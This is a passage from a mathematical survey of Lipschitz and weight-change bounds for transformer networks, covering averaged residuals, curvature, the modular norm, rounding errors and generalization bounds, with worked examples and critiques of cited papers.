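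The experiment supports the claim that the two layouts pass gradients differently. But both layouts used the same learning rate and 500 warm-up steps, and post-norm may need other settings, so the experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that gradient flow accounts for all of the difference in training.

### Averaging instead of adding

With plain residual additions, even blocks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the bound at every step. Large and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average:

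$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,f(x),\qquad\text{with bound}\quad 1-\alpha+\alpha L .$$

If $L=1$, the bound is 1 for any number of blocks. Twenty-four blocks then have a bound of 1, where plain addition gives $2^{24}$.

For larger $L$, the choice $\alpha=1/N$ with $N$ blocks still removes the dependence on depth, because

$$\Big(1+\frac{L-1}{N}\Big)^N\le e^{L-1}.$$

With $L=3$, no depth takes the bound above $e^2\approx7.4$. Plain addition gives $4^{24}\approx3\cdot10^{14}$ for 24 blocks.

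Averaging changes the function that the network computes. The skip path multiplies the original input by $(1-1/N)^N$, which is 0.36 for 24 blocks. Averaging also scales each block's contribution by $1/24$. Larger weights can restore the contribution, but they raise $L$ again.

### Networks without normalization

Without normalization, we have to show block by block that the vectors stay within the length limit that attention needs. Newhouse and colleagues do this with averaged residuals and an attention scale of $1/d_Q$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d_Q}$, where $d_Q$ is the query width. They also multiply the output of attention by 1/3.

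Let $R_k$ be a limit on the RMS size of every token vector after $k$ blocks, and let $K_k$ be a Lipschitz bound for the map from the embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer, to that point. The embeddings have RMS size at most 1, so $R_0=1$ and $K_0=1$. The first pass computes all the sizes, and the second computes the Lipschitz bounds from them:

$$R_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)R_k+\alpha S_k,\qquad K_{k+1}=K_k\,(1-\alpha+\alpha L_k).$$

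Here $S_k$ limits the size of the block's output and $L_k$ is the block's Lipschitz bound. We write $w$ for the RMS operator norm of a matrix and $s$ for the attention scale. For a layer with one head, the value path and the score path then give the following:

| Block | Output size $S_k$ | Lipschitz bound $L_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $\tfrac13w_Ow_VR_k$ | $\tfrac13w_Ow_V\,(1+2\,s\,d_Q\,w_Qw_KR_k^2)$ |
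| MLP with GELU/1.1289 | $w_{\text{out}}w_{\text{in}}R_k/1.1289$ | $w_{\text{out}}w_{\text{in}}$ |

Two entries differ from the published procedure. The MLP's Lipschitz bound omits the mistaken division by 1.1289 described earlier, and the attention scale enters differently. Doubling $s$ doubles every score and every change in a score, so the bound on the score path must grow in proportion to $s\,d_Q$. Newhouse and colleagues move the scale into the queries and keys, multiplying the length of each by $\sqrt{s\,d_Q}$, and then multiply their bound by this square root. This accounts for the longer queries and keys but not for the larger changes in them. The square root is enough only if the remaining steps also use the rescaled matrices. With $s=1/d_Q$, the factor is 1 either way. With the usual $s=1/\sqrt{d_Q}$ and $d_Q=64$, the correct factor is 8, while the square root gives 2.8.

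In a twelve-layer network with $\alpha=1/24$, $s=1/d_Q$ and all matrices of norm 1, attention has $L_0=\tfrac13(1+2)=1$, the MLP also has a bound of 1, and no token vector exceeds size 1. The network therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Now let all the norms be 2. The first attention block has $L_0=\tfrac43(1+8)=12$, and every MLP has a bound of 4. The size limit on the token vectors grows by 12% per layer and reaches almost 4 at the end. Since the score path contains $R_k^2$, the bound for the last attention block is 134. The network's bound is about 850,000, whereas it would be about 380 if the token vectors stayed at size 1. Dividing the MLP bounds by 1.1289 would wrongly lower the network's bound to 690,000.

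Averaging therefore removes the exponential growth with depth only if the sizes stay bounded. Once the weight norms exceed 1, the sizes grow from layer to layer, and the attention bounds grow with the squares of the sizes.

### Weights that shrink with depth

Another way to limit the product is to make the matrices smaller in deeper networks. The score path of attention contains the norms of four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If each has norm $b$, the path contributes $Cb^4$ to the layer bound, where $C$ collects everything else. Over $N$ layers,

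$$(1+Cb^4)^N\le e^{NCb^4}.$$

The right side stays bounded as $N$ grows if $b$ is at most proportional to $N^{-1/4}$. If $b$ shrinks more slowly, $Nb^4$ grows without limit, and so does the product. Emadi generalizes this to $N^{-1/m}$ for a path that contains $m$ matrices.

The argument covers only the score path. The value path contains two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and contributes $b^2$, which is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$. For 1000 layers, $b=1000^{-1/4}\approx0.18$ and $b^2\approx0.032$, so the value path alone gives $1.032^{1000}\approx3\cdot10^{13}$. We can control both paths by shrinking only $W_V$ and $W_O$, each in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. Both paths contain these two matrices, so both contributions then fall like $1/N$. The two MLP matrices need the same exponent.

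One of Emadi's predictions does not follow from his rule. For models that use the same matrix for queries and keys, he counts three matrices and predicts $N^{-1/3}$. But the shared matrix still appears twice in the score, so the bound contains the square of its norm, and his rule still gives $N^{-1/4}$.

He also thinks the derivation explains DeepNorm, a method for training post-norm transformers with more than 1000 layers. By his description, DeepNorm multiplies each block's output by about $(2N)^{-1/4}$ and starts training with smaller attention matrices. The matching exponent is weak evidence for this explanation, because the derivation shrinks each of four matrices by $N^{-1/4}$, for a total factor of $1/N$, while a multiplier on the output applies only once.

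A bound that does not grow with depth can still be enormous. In the GPT-2-sized example, the twelve score paths give $C=12\cdot192=2304$ at slope 1. With $b=N^{-1/4}$, the product approaches $e^{2304}$, about $10^{1000}$, for deep networks.

### Curvature and higher derivatives

A Lipschitz bound limits the slope of a function but not how quickly the slope changes. The functions $x$ and $\sin(100x)/100$ both have Lipschitz constant 1. The first has the same slope everywhere, while the slope of the second falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to −1 at $x \approx 0.03$.

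This matters for local bounds. If the second derivative of $f$ is at most $M$ near $x$, a disturbance $v$ can raise the local Lipschitz constant by at most $M\|v\|$, and therefore

$$\|f(x+v)-f(x)\|\le\Big(\|J_f(x)\|+\tfrac12M\|v\|\Big)\|v\| .$$

A limit $M$ on curvature therefore lets us use a measurement at one input to guarantee a bound for nearby inputs. For attention, $M$ can be large. In the scalar example with tokens 0 and 20, moving the first token from 0 to 2 lowers the slope from 100.5 to almost zero, so the second derivative must reach at least 50 in magnitude somewhere in between.

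Curvature also builds up faster than slope in a chain. Differentiating $g(f(x))$ twice gives

$$M_{g\circ f}\le M_g\,L_f^2+L_g\,M_f ,$$

where the slope of the earlier function enters squared. Take 24 plain residual blocks, each with $L=1$ and a second derivative of at most $M$. The rule gives $2^{23}(2^{24}-1)M\approx1.4\cdot10^{14}M$, roughly half the square of the Lipschitz bound. With averaged residuals, each step has slope at most 1 and contributes $M/24$, so the total is just $M$.

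Large and colleagues prove this result for weights as well as inputs. Suppose each block has Lipschitz bounds of 1 for both. Let its second derivatives be at most $a$ with respect to the weights, $c$ with respect to the input, and $b$ for the mixed second derivatives. The corresponding bounds for the averaged network are then $a+b+c/3$ for the weights, $c$ for the input, and $b+c/2$ for the mixed derivatives, at any depth. The bound for the weights determines how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights move, which limits how large a training step can safely be.

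The same method extends to third and higher derivatives, but the number of terms from the chain rule grows rapidly with the order. In *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*, Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues derive explicit bounds of every order for a multi-head, post-norm transformer block. In their numerical examples, LayerNorm has the largest bound of any component at low orders, but the bounds for attention and the MLP overtake it at higher orders. They get smaller values by bounding different kinds of partial derivatives separately instead of using one bound for each order, and they provide code that computes the bounds.

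They are meant to bound how much worse a trained model can do on future data than on its training data. Such a bound depends on how many different functions the model could have learned. A limit on the first derivative alone admits many functions that no transformer of the given size can compute, including ones that oscillate like $\sin(100x)/100$ but far faster. Limits on higher derivatives exclude more of these functions, so the bound tightens faster as the amount of data grows. But the constants in the bound also increase steeply with the order of the derivative, so bounds based on the first few derivatives are tighter for small samples.

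## Bounding the effect of a change in the weights

The input bounds of the last three sections keep the weights fixed. For weight bounds we fix the input instead, starting with a single matrix, where a change $\Delta W$ moves the output by at most $\|\Delta W\|\,\|x\|$. The effect of a given $\Delta W$ grows in proportion to the length of $x$, so a weight bound needs a limit on token length even for a single matrix, whereas input bounds need one only for attention and gated MLPs. We again use $B$ for that limit, and we measure a change in a sequence by the largest Euclidean movement of any token. Biases are an exception, since changing the bias at the end of a block moves the output by exactly that change, whatever the input.

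### The MLP matrices

In the classic MLP, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, a change in $W_1$ moves the hidden vector by at most $\|\Delta W_1\|B$ before the activation. The activation and $W_2$ then multiply this movement by at most $L_\sigma\|W_2\|$. The effect of a change in $W_2$ depends on the length of the hidden vector after the activation. ReLU and GELU never increase a number's absolute value, so this length is at most $\|W_1\|B$. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* uses the activation's steepest slope, $L_\sigma$, in the bounds for both matrices. This is valid for any activation with $\sigma(0)=0$, but with GELU it makes the bound for $W_2$ 13% too large.

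In the gated MLP, the hidden vector is a product of two functions of $x$, so the bounds for all three weight matrices grow with $B^2$. A change in $W_{\text{down}}$ moves the output by at most $r_{\text{gate}}\|W_{\text{up}}\|B^2\,\|\Delta W_{\text{down}}\|$, a change in $W_{\text{up}}$ by at most $\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,r_{\text{gate}}B^2\,\|\Delta W_{\text{up}}\|$, and a change in $W_{\text{gate}}$ by at most $1.1\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,r_{\text{up}}B^2\,\|\Delta W_{\text{gate}}\|$. Here $r_{\text{gate}}$ and $r_{\text{up}}$ are the lengths of the longest rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$.

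### The attention matrices

A change in $W_V$ moves every value by at most $\|\Delta W_V\|B$. The softmax weights don't depend on $W_V$, so the head's output, an average of the values, moves by at most the same amount. A change in $W_O$ multiplies the stacked head outputs. Head $h$ returns a vector no longer than $\|W_V^{(h)}\|B$, so the stack has length at most $B\,(\sum_h\|W_V^{(h)}\|^2)^{1/2}$.

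The query matrix acts through the scores. If $W_Q$ changes, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ changes by

$$|\Delta s_{ij}|=\frac{|(\Delta W_Q\,x_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\le\frac{B^2\,\|\Delta W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The softmax turns this into a total change in the weights of at most $\theta$ times as much, where $\theta\le1$ is Emadi's softmax factor. These weights multiply values no longer than $\|W_V\|B$, so the head's output moves by at most

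$$\theta\,\frac{B^3}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\|\Delta W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|\,\|W_V\| .$$

For $W_K$, exchange the roles of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The cube comes from three token vectors: the query's, the key's and the value's.

This bound can be exact. Suppose there are two one-dimensional tokens, $B$ and $-B$, with $W_K=W_V=1$ and $W_Q=w$. The first token has scores $wB^2$ and $-wB^2$, so its output is $B\tanh(wB^2)$. At $w=0$, the derivative of this output with respect to $w$ is $B^3$, which equals the bound with $\theta=1$.

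The table lists the bounds for a block's output, including the factor for the head's part of $W_O$. The last column uses the GPT-2-sized model from the previous section, where $B^2=768$, every matrix has spectral norm 1 and $\theta=1$.

| Matrix that changes | Movement per unit of change | GPT-2 size |
|---|---|---|
| $W_V$, one head | $\|W_O^{(h)}\|\,B$ | 27.7 |
| $W_O$ | $B\,(\sum_h\|W_V^{(h)}\|^2)^{1/2}$ | 96 |
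| $W_Q$, one head | $\theta B^3\|W_K\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O^{(h)}\|/\sqrt{d_h}$ | 2,660 |
| $W_K$, one head | $\theta B^3\|W_Q\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O^{(h)}\|/\sqrt{d_h}$ | 2,660 |
| $W_1$ | $L_\sigma\|W_2\|\,B$ | 31.3 |
| $W_2$ | $\|W_1\|\,B$ | 27.7 |

By these bounds, the head's contribution is about a hundred times as sensitive to changes in the query and key matrices as to changes in the value matrix. The larger bounds are useful only for small changes, however. The contribution has norm at most 27.7, so it cannot move by more than 55.4, and the bound for $W_Q$ is tighter than that only when $\|\Delta W_Q\|$ is below about 0.02.

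### Swapping one layer at a time

To bound the effect of changing all the weights of a network, we replace them layer by layer. Let layer $k$ have old weights $w_k$ and new weights $w_k'$. Start with the old network, switch layer 1 to its new weights, then layer 2, and so on up to layer $N$. When we switch layer $k$, the layers below it already have their new weights and don't change, so layer $k$ receives the same input before and after the switch. Its output moves by at most $S_k\|w_k'-w_k\|$, where $S_k$ is the layer's weight bound. The layers above still have their old weights, and layer $j$ enlarges the movement by at most its input bound $K_j$. Adding up all the switches gives

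$$\|f(x;w')-f(x;w)\|\le\sum_{k=1}^N\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^NK_j\Big)\,S_k\,\|w_k'-w_k\| .$$

We can test this on $y=w_2w_1x$ with $w_1=w_2=2$ and $x=1$, raising both weights by 0.1. The output goes from 4 to $2.1^2=4.41$, a change of 0.41. Switching $w_1$ to its new value moves the intermediate result by 0.1, which the old $w_2$ doubles to 0.2. Switching $w_2$ then adds $0.1\times 2.1=0.21$, where 2.1 is the new intermediate result. The two contributions sum to exactly 0.41.

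Computing both sensitivities at the old weights would have given $0.2+0.2=0.4$, which is less than the true change and therefore not a bound. $S_k$ must hold for the activations that the new lower layers produce. For a nonlinear layer, it must also hold for every weight setting on the path from $w_k$ to $w_k'$, because the bound comes from adding up derivatives along that path. In the two-token example with $B=3$, the slope is about $1.6\cdot10^{-6}$ at both $w=1$ and $w=-1$, but the output changes from 3 to −3 between them because the slope reaches 27 along the way. The easiest remedy is to choose norm limits that both the old and the new matrices satisfy. Every matrix on the straight line between them then also satisfies the limits, because the spectral norm on that line never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

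The same procedure gives $S_k$ for a whole layer. In a pre-norm layer, a change in the attention weights still has to pass through the MLP step, so

$$S=(1+\lambda L_{\text{MLP}})\,S_{\text{attn}}+S_{\text{MLP}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz bound of normalization, and $S_{\text{attn}}$ and $S_{\text{MLP}}$ bound the two blocks' responses to their own weights. This assumes that we measure the change in a layer by its largest matrix change, so that the separate effects add. The scale $\gamma$ of a normalization is a weight as well. Changing it moves each normalized token by at most $\sqrt d\,\max_i|\Delta\gamma_i|$, and the block that follows multiplies this by its input bound.

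A bound for a change in one layer's weights therefore includes the input bounds of all later layers as factors, so any looseness in them carries over. In the GPT-2-sized model with normalization slope 1, each layer has an input bound of 4,930. A change $\delta$ in one head's $W_V$ moves the output by at most $59\,\delta$ if the head is in the last layer. If the head is in the first layer, the bound is $4930^{11}\approx4\cdot10^{40}$ times as large. Since twelve layers add at most 1,485 to a token vector, two networks within these norm limits differ by at most 2,970 on the same input. For the first layer, the Lipschitz bound is smaller than 2,970 only when $\delta$ is below about $10^{-39}$.

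#### From the network to the training loss

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* extends the sum to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Its model averages the final token vectors and applies a readout matrix of norm at most 1. Suppose all $N$ blocks have the same input bound $K>1$ and weight bound $S$, where $S$ adds up the movements of all $n$ tokens. If $a$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the model's output, the bound for all the weights together is

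$$a\left(B+K^N\Big(1+\frac{S}{n(K-1)}\Big)\right).$$

The term $B$ covers a change in the readout matrix, and $K^N$ covers a change in the token embeddings, which passes through every block. The last term is the layer-swapping sum, $S\,(1+K+\dots+K^{N-1})/n$, rounded up.

The paper uses this bound to explain an experiment comparing ordinary attention with top-$k$ attention, in which each position attends only to its $k$ highest-scoring tokens. With $k=5$, models using top-$k$ attention reached 95% training accuracy in fewer passes over the data on seven of eight tasks. They took 121 passes instead of 167 on a task with nested list operations, and 6 instead of 53 on a simple string task. Standard guarantees for gradient descent improve when the loss has a smaller Lipschitz constant, and the paper's constants are smaller for top-$k$ attention if its scores have a smaller spread.

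The explanation depends on a factor, $e^\delta$, that can be removed from the bound for ordinary attention. The paper merges the query and key matrices into one, and its bound on the effect of changing this matrix is $e^{\delta}\,n\,\|W_V\|B^3$, where $\delta$ is the largest spread of the scores in a row. For $\delta=200$, $e^\delta$ is about $10^{87}$. Measuring the change in the scores by its largest entry, as above, replaces $e^\delta$ by $\theta\le1$. The bound for ordinary attention is then at most $n\|W_V\|B^3$ for any spread, while the paper's bound for top-$k$ attention is always more than twice that. The faster training is real, but these bounds don't explain it.

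When two tokens tie for the last place in top-$k$ attention, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can swap one for the other and make the output jump. The paper excludes this by assuming a minimum gap between the scores that the mask keeps and those it drops.

### The modular norm

Large and colleagues turned the layer-swapping sum into a way of measuring weight changes. They call a module well-normed if two conditions hold to first order at every allowed input and weight setting. A weight change of size 1 must move the module's output by at most 1, and an input change of size 1 must move it by at most $\mu$, the module's sensitivity. The first condition sets the scale for measuring the weights so that the weight bound is always 1.

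Each module also has a mass, a number that the user chooses to set its share of the learning. If module 1 feeds into module 2, the masses add to $m=m_1+m_2$, the sensitivities multiply, and the norm of a joint weight change is

$$\|(\Delta w_1,\Delta w_2)\|=\max\Big(\mu_2\,\frac{m}{m_1}\,\|\Delta w_1\|,\;\frac{m}{m_2}\,\|\Delta w_2\|\Big).$$

If we call this number $r$, the change in module 1 reaches the output through module 2 and moves it by at most $\mu_2\|\Delta w_1\|$, which is at most $r\,m_1/m$. The change in module 2 moves the output by at most $r\,m_2/m$. Together they move it by at most $r$, so the combined module is well-normed too. When two modules are side by side, neither feeds the other, so the factor $\mu_2$ disappears and the sensitivities add. Large and colleagues therefore multiply the output of attention by 1/3, because the queries, keys and values each contribute a sensitivity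 of 1 and the total would otherwise be 3.

Applying the rules repeatedly gives a norm for the weights of a whole network. In a residual network with $N$ averaged blocks, each block's output is multiplied by $1/N$, but each block has $1/N$ of the total mass. These factors cancel, so the norm is the largest weight change in any block. A step of a given size therefore allows the same change in each block, regardless of the network's depth.

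#### Learning rates that transfer

The practical aim was to choose the learning rate, the size of each training step, on a small model and reuse it on a large one. With the usual optimizers, the best learning rate often shifts as a model gets wider or deeper. Large and colleagues used Adam or gradient descent with momentum to compute an update. They then rescaled each matrix's part of the update so that the whole update had size 1 in the modular norm, and multiplied it by the learning rate.

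They trained small GPT models on web text for 10,000 steps with a context of 128 tokens. In one series they varied the width with three transformer blocks, and in the other they varied the number of blocks at width 128. The best learning rate stayed roughly the same in both series. Normalized Adam and gradient descent scaled better than the unmodified versions on two kinds of image classifier. The best split of mass between the hidden layers and the ends of the network carried over from small to large models. For GPT they recommend a hidden mass of about 5, with 1 each for the input and output layers, which gives the hidden layers five sevenths of the permitted change. The rescaling added 23% to the training time in a small test.

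The experiments show that the norm is a useful guide, but they ran outside the conditions of the theorem. A linear module is well-normed only while its matrix has norm at most 1 and its input has RMS size at most 1. The models met the first condition at the start, but nothing enforced it afterwards. Some of the declared sensitivities also describe typical inputs instead of the worst case. LayerNorm and $\sqrt2$ times GELU are both given a sensitivity of 1, although LayerNorm's slope can be in the hundreds and the steepest slope of the scaled GELU is about 1.6. Part of the benefit may also come from the redesigned architecture, since the learning rate of unmodified Adam transferred better on it than on a standard GPT implementation.

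The same caution applies to the paper's bound on the curvature of the loss. For cross-entropy loss over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the strict constant for the last step can be as large as $V/2$, which is 25,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Large and colleagues suggest using 1 instead, assuming that weight changes have no special alignment with the steep directions, but they concede that this assumption may be dubious.

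They proposed enforcing the norm limits throughout training as future work, and Newhouse and colleagues later enforced them this way. The Muon optimizer also controls the spectral norm of each update (see the section on training).

### Different weights, same function

Multiplying $W_Q$ by a number $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ changes the weight bounds, even though every score and the function that the network computes stay the same. The bound for $W_Q$ contains $\|W_K\|$, which becomes $c$ times smaller, and the bound for $W_K$ contains $\|W_Q\|$, which becomes $c$ times larger.

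Part of this difference is real, because the rescaled model responds more strongly to a training step of the same size. Suppose both matrices have norm 1 and a step can change each by $\eta$. Their combined effect on the scores is then proportional to $\eta+\eta=2\eta$. After rescaling with $c=10$, it is proportional to $0.1\eta+10\eta=10.1\eta$, because a change of $\eta$ in the smaller key matrix is multiplied by queries that are ten times as long. The difference disappears if we measure each change relative to the size of its matrix.

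The bound can greatly overestimate the change in output between two given sets of weights. In the GPT-2-sized head, going from $(W_Q,W_K)$ to $(10W_Q,W_K/10)$ changes the matrices by 9 and 0.9. The swapping sum gives $2660\cdot9+2660\cdot10\cdot0.9\approx48{,}000$, although the output does not change.

For attention without rotary embeddings, we can avoid this problem by again working with the product $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_h}$. The head's output then changes by at most $\theta B^3\|\Delta A\|\,\|W_V\|$, which is zero in this example. The bound is also zero if we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $G$ and $W_K$ by the transpose of $G^{-1}$, because the product stays the same. The value and output matrices of a head have the same kind of symmetry, which we can handle by using their product. Models that normalize queries and keys have another symmetry, because scaling $W_Q$ alone leaves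 the scores almost unchanged.

#### Path bounds for ReLU networks

ReLU networks have a similar symmetry at every hidden unit, since $\max(0,cu)=c\max(0,u)$ for positive $c$. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the function. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that such rescaling can make any weight bound based on an ordinary norm arbitrarily pessimistic.

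Their alternative follows each path from an input to an output and multiplies the weights along it. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the list of these products for all paths, with additional paths that start at the biases. If no weight changes sign between $w$ and $w'$, then

$$\|f(x;w)-f(x;w')\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\;\|\Phi(w)-\Phi(w')\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ the largest one. Rescaling a unit cancels within every path, so the right side does not change.

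When both weights in $y=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ increase from 2 to 2.1, with $x=1$, the product along the only path rises from 4 to 4.41. The path bound therefore gives 0.41, which is the exact change in the output. An earlier norm-based bound that Gonon and colleagues quote gives 1.68. If we rewrite the original network with $w_1=20$ and $w_2=0.2$, it computes the same function and the path bound is still 0.41, but the norm-based bound rises to 2,864.

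A large network has too many paths to list, but one forward pass can compute the sum of all absolute path products. This takes about 15 milliseconds for the image classifier ResNet-18. If every weight moves towards zero or stays the same, as in pruning or rounding towards zero, the sums for $w$ and $w'$ differ by exactly $\|\Phi(w)-\Phi(w')\|_1$. The bound ignores cancellation between paths because it adds absolute values.

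The theorem covers pooling, convolutions and skip connections but not attention. Softmax, GELU and SiLU do not scale with their inputs the way ReLU does. In a gated MLP, though, the entries of $W_{\text{up}}x$ enter linearly, so scaling a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $1/c$ leaves the function unchanged. A transformer has several separate rescaling symmetries, and some of them leave the products of neighbouring matrices unchanged.

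### Rounding errors as weight changes

A computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each operation. The largest relative error of one rounding is the unit roundoff $u$, about $6\cdot10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. A classical result says that the computed value of $Wx$ equals $(W+\Delta W)x$ exactly for some small $\Delta W$. Each entry of $\Delta W$ is at most

$$\gamma_d=\frac{du}{1-du}$$

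times the corresponding entry of $W$ in absolute value, where $d$ is the number of terms in each sum. Rounding therefore acts like a small change in the weights, and a weight bound limits its effect. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, use this idea to follow rounding errors through a transformer. In their analysis of attention, they assign part of the error to $W_Q$ and part to $W_V$.

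At width 1024 in 32-bit arithmetic, $\gamma_d$ is about $6\cdot10^{-5}$. A query matrix with 64 rows and spectral norm 1 has Frobenius norm at most 8, so $\|\Delta W_Q\|$ is at most about 0.0005. With $B=32$ and the other norms equal to 1, the factor $B^3/\sqrt{d_h}$ is 4096. By our bounds, rounding in this one matrix product therefore moves the head's output by at most 2, which is 6% of its greatest possible length. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, $u$ is 1/256 and $du=4$. The formula for $\gamma_d$ requires $du<1$, so it gives no guarantee unless the hardware adds up the products in higher precision, as it usually does.

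Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the relative error of the worst single entry in the output. For a model with RMSNorm, $N$ layers, $n$ tokens, width $d$ and MLP width $D$, their bound is, to first order in $u$,

$$\frac{9^N}{8}\,(6n+23d+D)\,u$$

times one further factor per layer. With 12 layers, 1024 tokens, $d=768$ and $D=3072$, this expression alone is about $6\cdot10^7$ in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.1 in 64-bit. The factor for each layer includes

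$$1+4\sqrt d\;\sigma_{\max}\big(|W_K|^\top|W_Q|\big)\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W_K^\top W_Q)}{\sigma_{\min}(W_K^\top W_Q)} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values and the bars mean absolute values entry by entry. If $W_K^\top W_Q$ has norm 1, this is at least 112, which adds another 24 orders of magnitude over 12 layers.

Their analysis assumes a single head as wide as the model. In an ordinary head of width 64, $W_K^\top W_Q$ has rank at most 64, so its smallest singular value is zero and the bound is infinite. The proof divides by $\sigma_{\min}$ because it tracks relative errors in the scores, which are huge for a score near zero. The change in the softmax output depends on the absolute error of a score, which stays small in that case, so the bound for $W_Q$ derived earlier does not need $\sigma_{\min}$.

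In simulations of transformers with random weights, the typical error was far below the worst case. Across 5,000 such transformers with 40 layers and a width of 20, the mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, as in the theorem. The median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few very large errors dominated the mean. When Budzinskiy and colleagues multiplied $W_K^\top W_Q$ by a factor, the error grew roughly in proportion to the factor at 10 layers and to its square at 20, whereas the theorem would allow growth in proportion to its tenth and twentieth powers.

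For a single attention step, the relative error grew with the square of the input length. The output in that experiment grew in proportion to the input, so the absolute error grew with the cube of the input length, which matches the $B^3$ in the bound for $W_Q$. The paper recommends computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision and limiting the norm of $W_K^\top W_Q$.

### Counting functions for generalization bounds

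A weight bound of $10^{40}$ is useless for rounding errors, but it can still be used in a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. A generalization bound, like the bounds from higher derivatives in the previous section, depends on how many noticeably different functions the model can represent. The fewer there are, the less likely one of them is to fit the training data by luck.

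Suppose a model has $P$ weights, each between $-w$ and $w$, and its output moves by at most $\Lambda r$ when no weight changes by more than $r$. Place a grid over the possible values of each weight so that no value is further than $r$ from a grid point. This takes about $w/r$ points per weight. If we choose $r=\varepsilon/\Lambda$, every function that the model can represent lies within $\varepsilon$ of a function on the grid. The number of grid functions is an upper limit on the covering number, whose logarithm is therefore at most about

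$$P\,\ln\frac{w\Lambda}{\varepsilon} .$$

The constant $\Lambda$ appears only inside the logarithm, so a weight bound of $\Lambda=10^{264}$ adds $264\ln10\approx608$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) per weight. The gap between training and test performance is at most roughly the square root of the ratio of the whole expression to the number of training examples.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, carry this out for a small transformer that corrects errors in transmitted data. For one attention layer and $m$ training examples, their bound on the gap in the rate of wrong bits has the main term

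$$12\sqrt{\frac{\big(n+(2q+2)d^2\big)\,\ln\!\big(18\sqrt{md}\,C\,n^2\big)}{m}} ,$$

where $q$ is the ratio of the MLP's width to $d$. The number $C$ is a product of the limits on the weights and the input, and it contains the cube of the limit on token length, as the attention bounds lead us to expect.

A code with 63 bits, 45 of which carry data, has $n=81$. With $d=32$, $q=4$ and $C=1$, the main term falls to 0.1 at about 3.6 billion examples. With $C=10^{264}$, it takes about 94 billion, so raising the constant by 264 orders of magnitude multiplies the number of examples needed by 26. Even 3.6 billion is high for a model with about 10,000 weights, but a decoder's training examples are simulated noise, so one can generate as many as needed.

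The logarithm also reduces the benefit of a smaller constant. Zhang and colleagues show that a sparse attention mask, derived from the structure of the code, lowers the weight bound in proportion to the square root of the sparsity. If each position attends to a tenth of the others, the constant falls by a factor of about 3.2. In the example, this reduces the logarithm from 24.4 to 23.3 and the main term by about 2%.

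In a deep network, the logarithm turns the product of the layers' input bounds into a sum, so each weight's contribution to the logarithm of the covering number grows only in proportion to depth. The number of weights is the larger obstacle for language models. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and at 608 nats per weight, the logarithm of the covering number is about 75 billion. The bound is vacuous unless the number of independent examples is larger than that.

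Each token in a text depends on those before it, so tokens in the same text are not independent examples. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, therefore treat whole documents as the independent units. They model each document as having its own hidden context, which shapes all its word choices, and score only the prediction of the last token from all the earlier ones. A long document helps the model infer the context but counts as one example.

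## Checking a bound and measuring how loose it is

A derivation gives an upper limit on a Lipschitz constant, and measurements give lower limits. If two inputs in the domain are 1 apart and their outputs are 7 apart, the constant is at least 7. The local constant at any input inside the domain is a lower limit too. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, write both limits in one line. For a network $f$ with layers $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and a finite sample $S$ of inputs,

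$$\max_{x\in S}\|J_f(x)\|\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}(f;D)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^N\mathrm{Lip}(f_k;D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the set of inputs that can reach layer $k$. More measurements can only raise the left side, and a better derivation lowers the right side.

If a measurement exceeds the bound, there is an error somewhere. For one attention head, *LAWS* gives the constant

$$\|W_V\|+\frac{\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|}{2\sqrt{d_h}}\,\max_j\|v_j\| .$$

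For the scalar tokens 0 and 20 with all weights equal to 1, the formula gives 11. But the first output changes at a rate of 100.5 at those tokens, so the formula is not a bound. It leaves out the length of the tokens from which the keys are computed, which multiplies every change in a score. According to the paper's proof, a precise bound has another factor of $\sqrt n$, but with two tokens this only raises the figure to 15.

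A measurement below the bound is much weaker evidence, because a loose bound can hold even when its derivation contains a mistake. For example, measuring the whole network would not reveal the 4% error in the GELU constant from an earlier section when the network bound is $10^{101}$. It is therefore better to test each component separately, at inputs where its bound is nearly exact: two tied scores for softmax, $u=\sqrt2$ for GELU, and a token vector with equal entries for LayerNorm.

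### Computing a local constant

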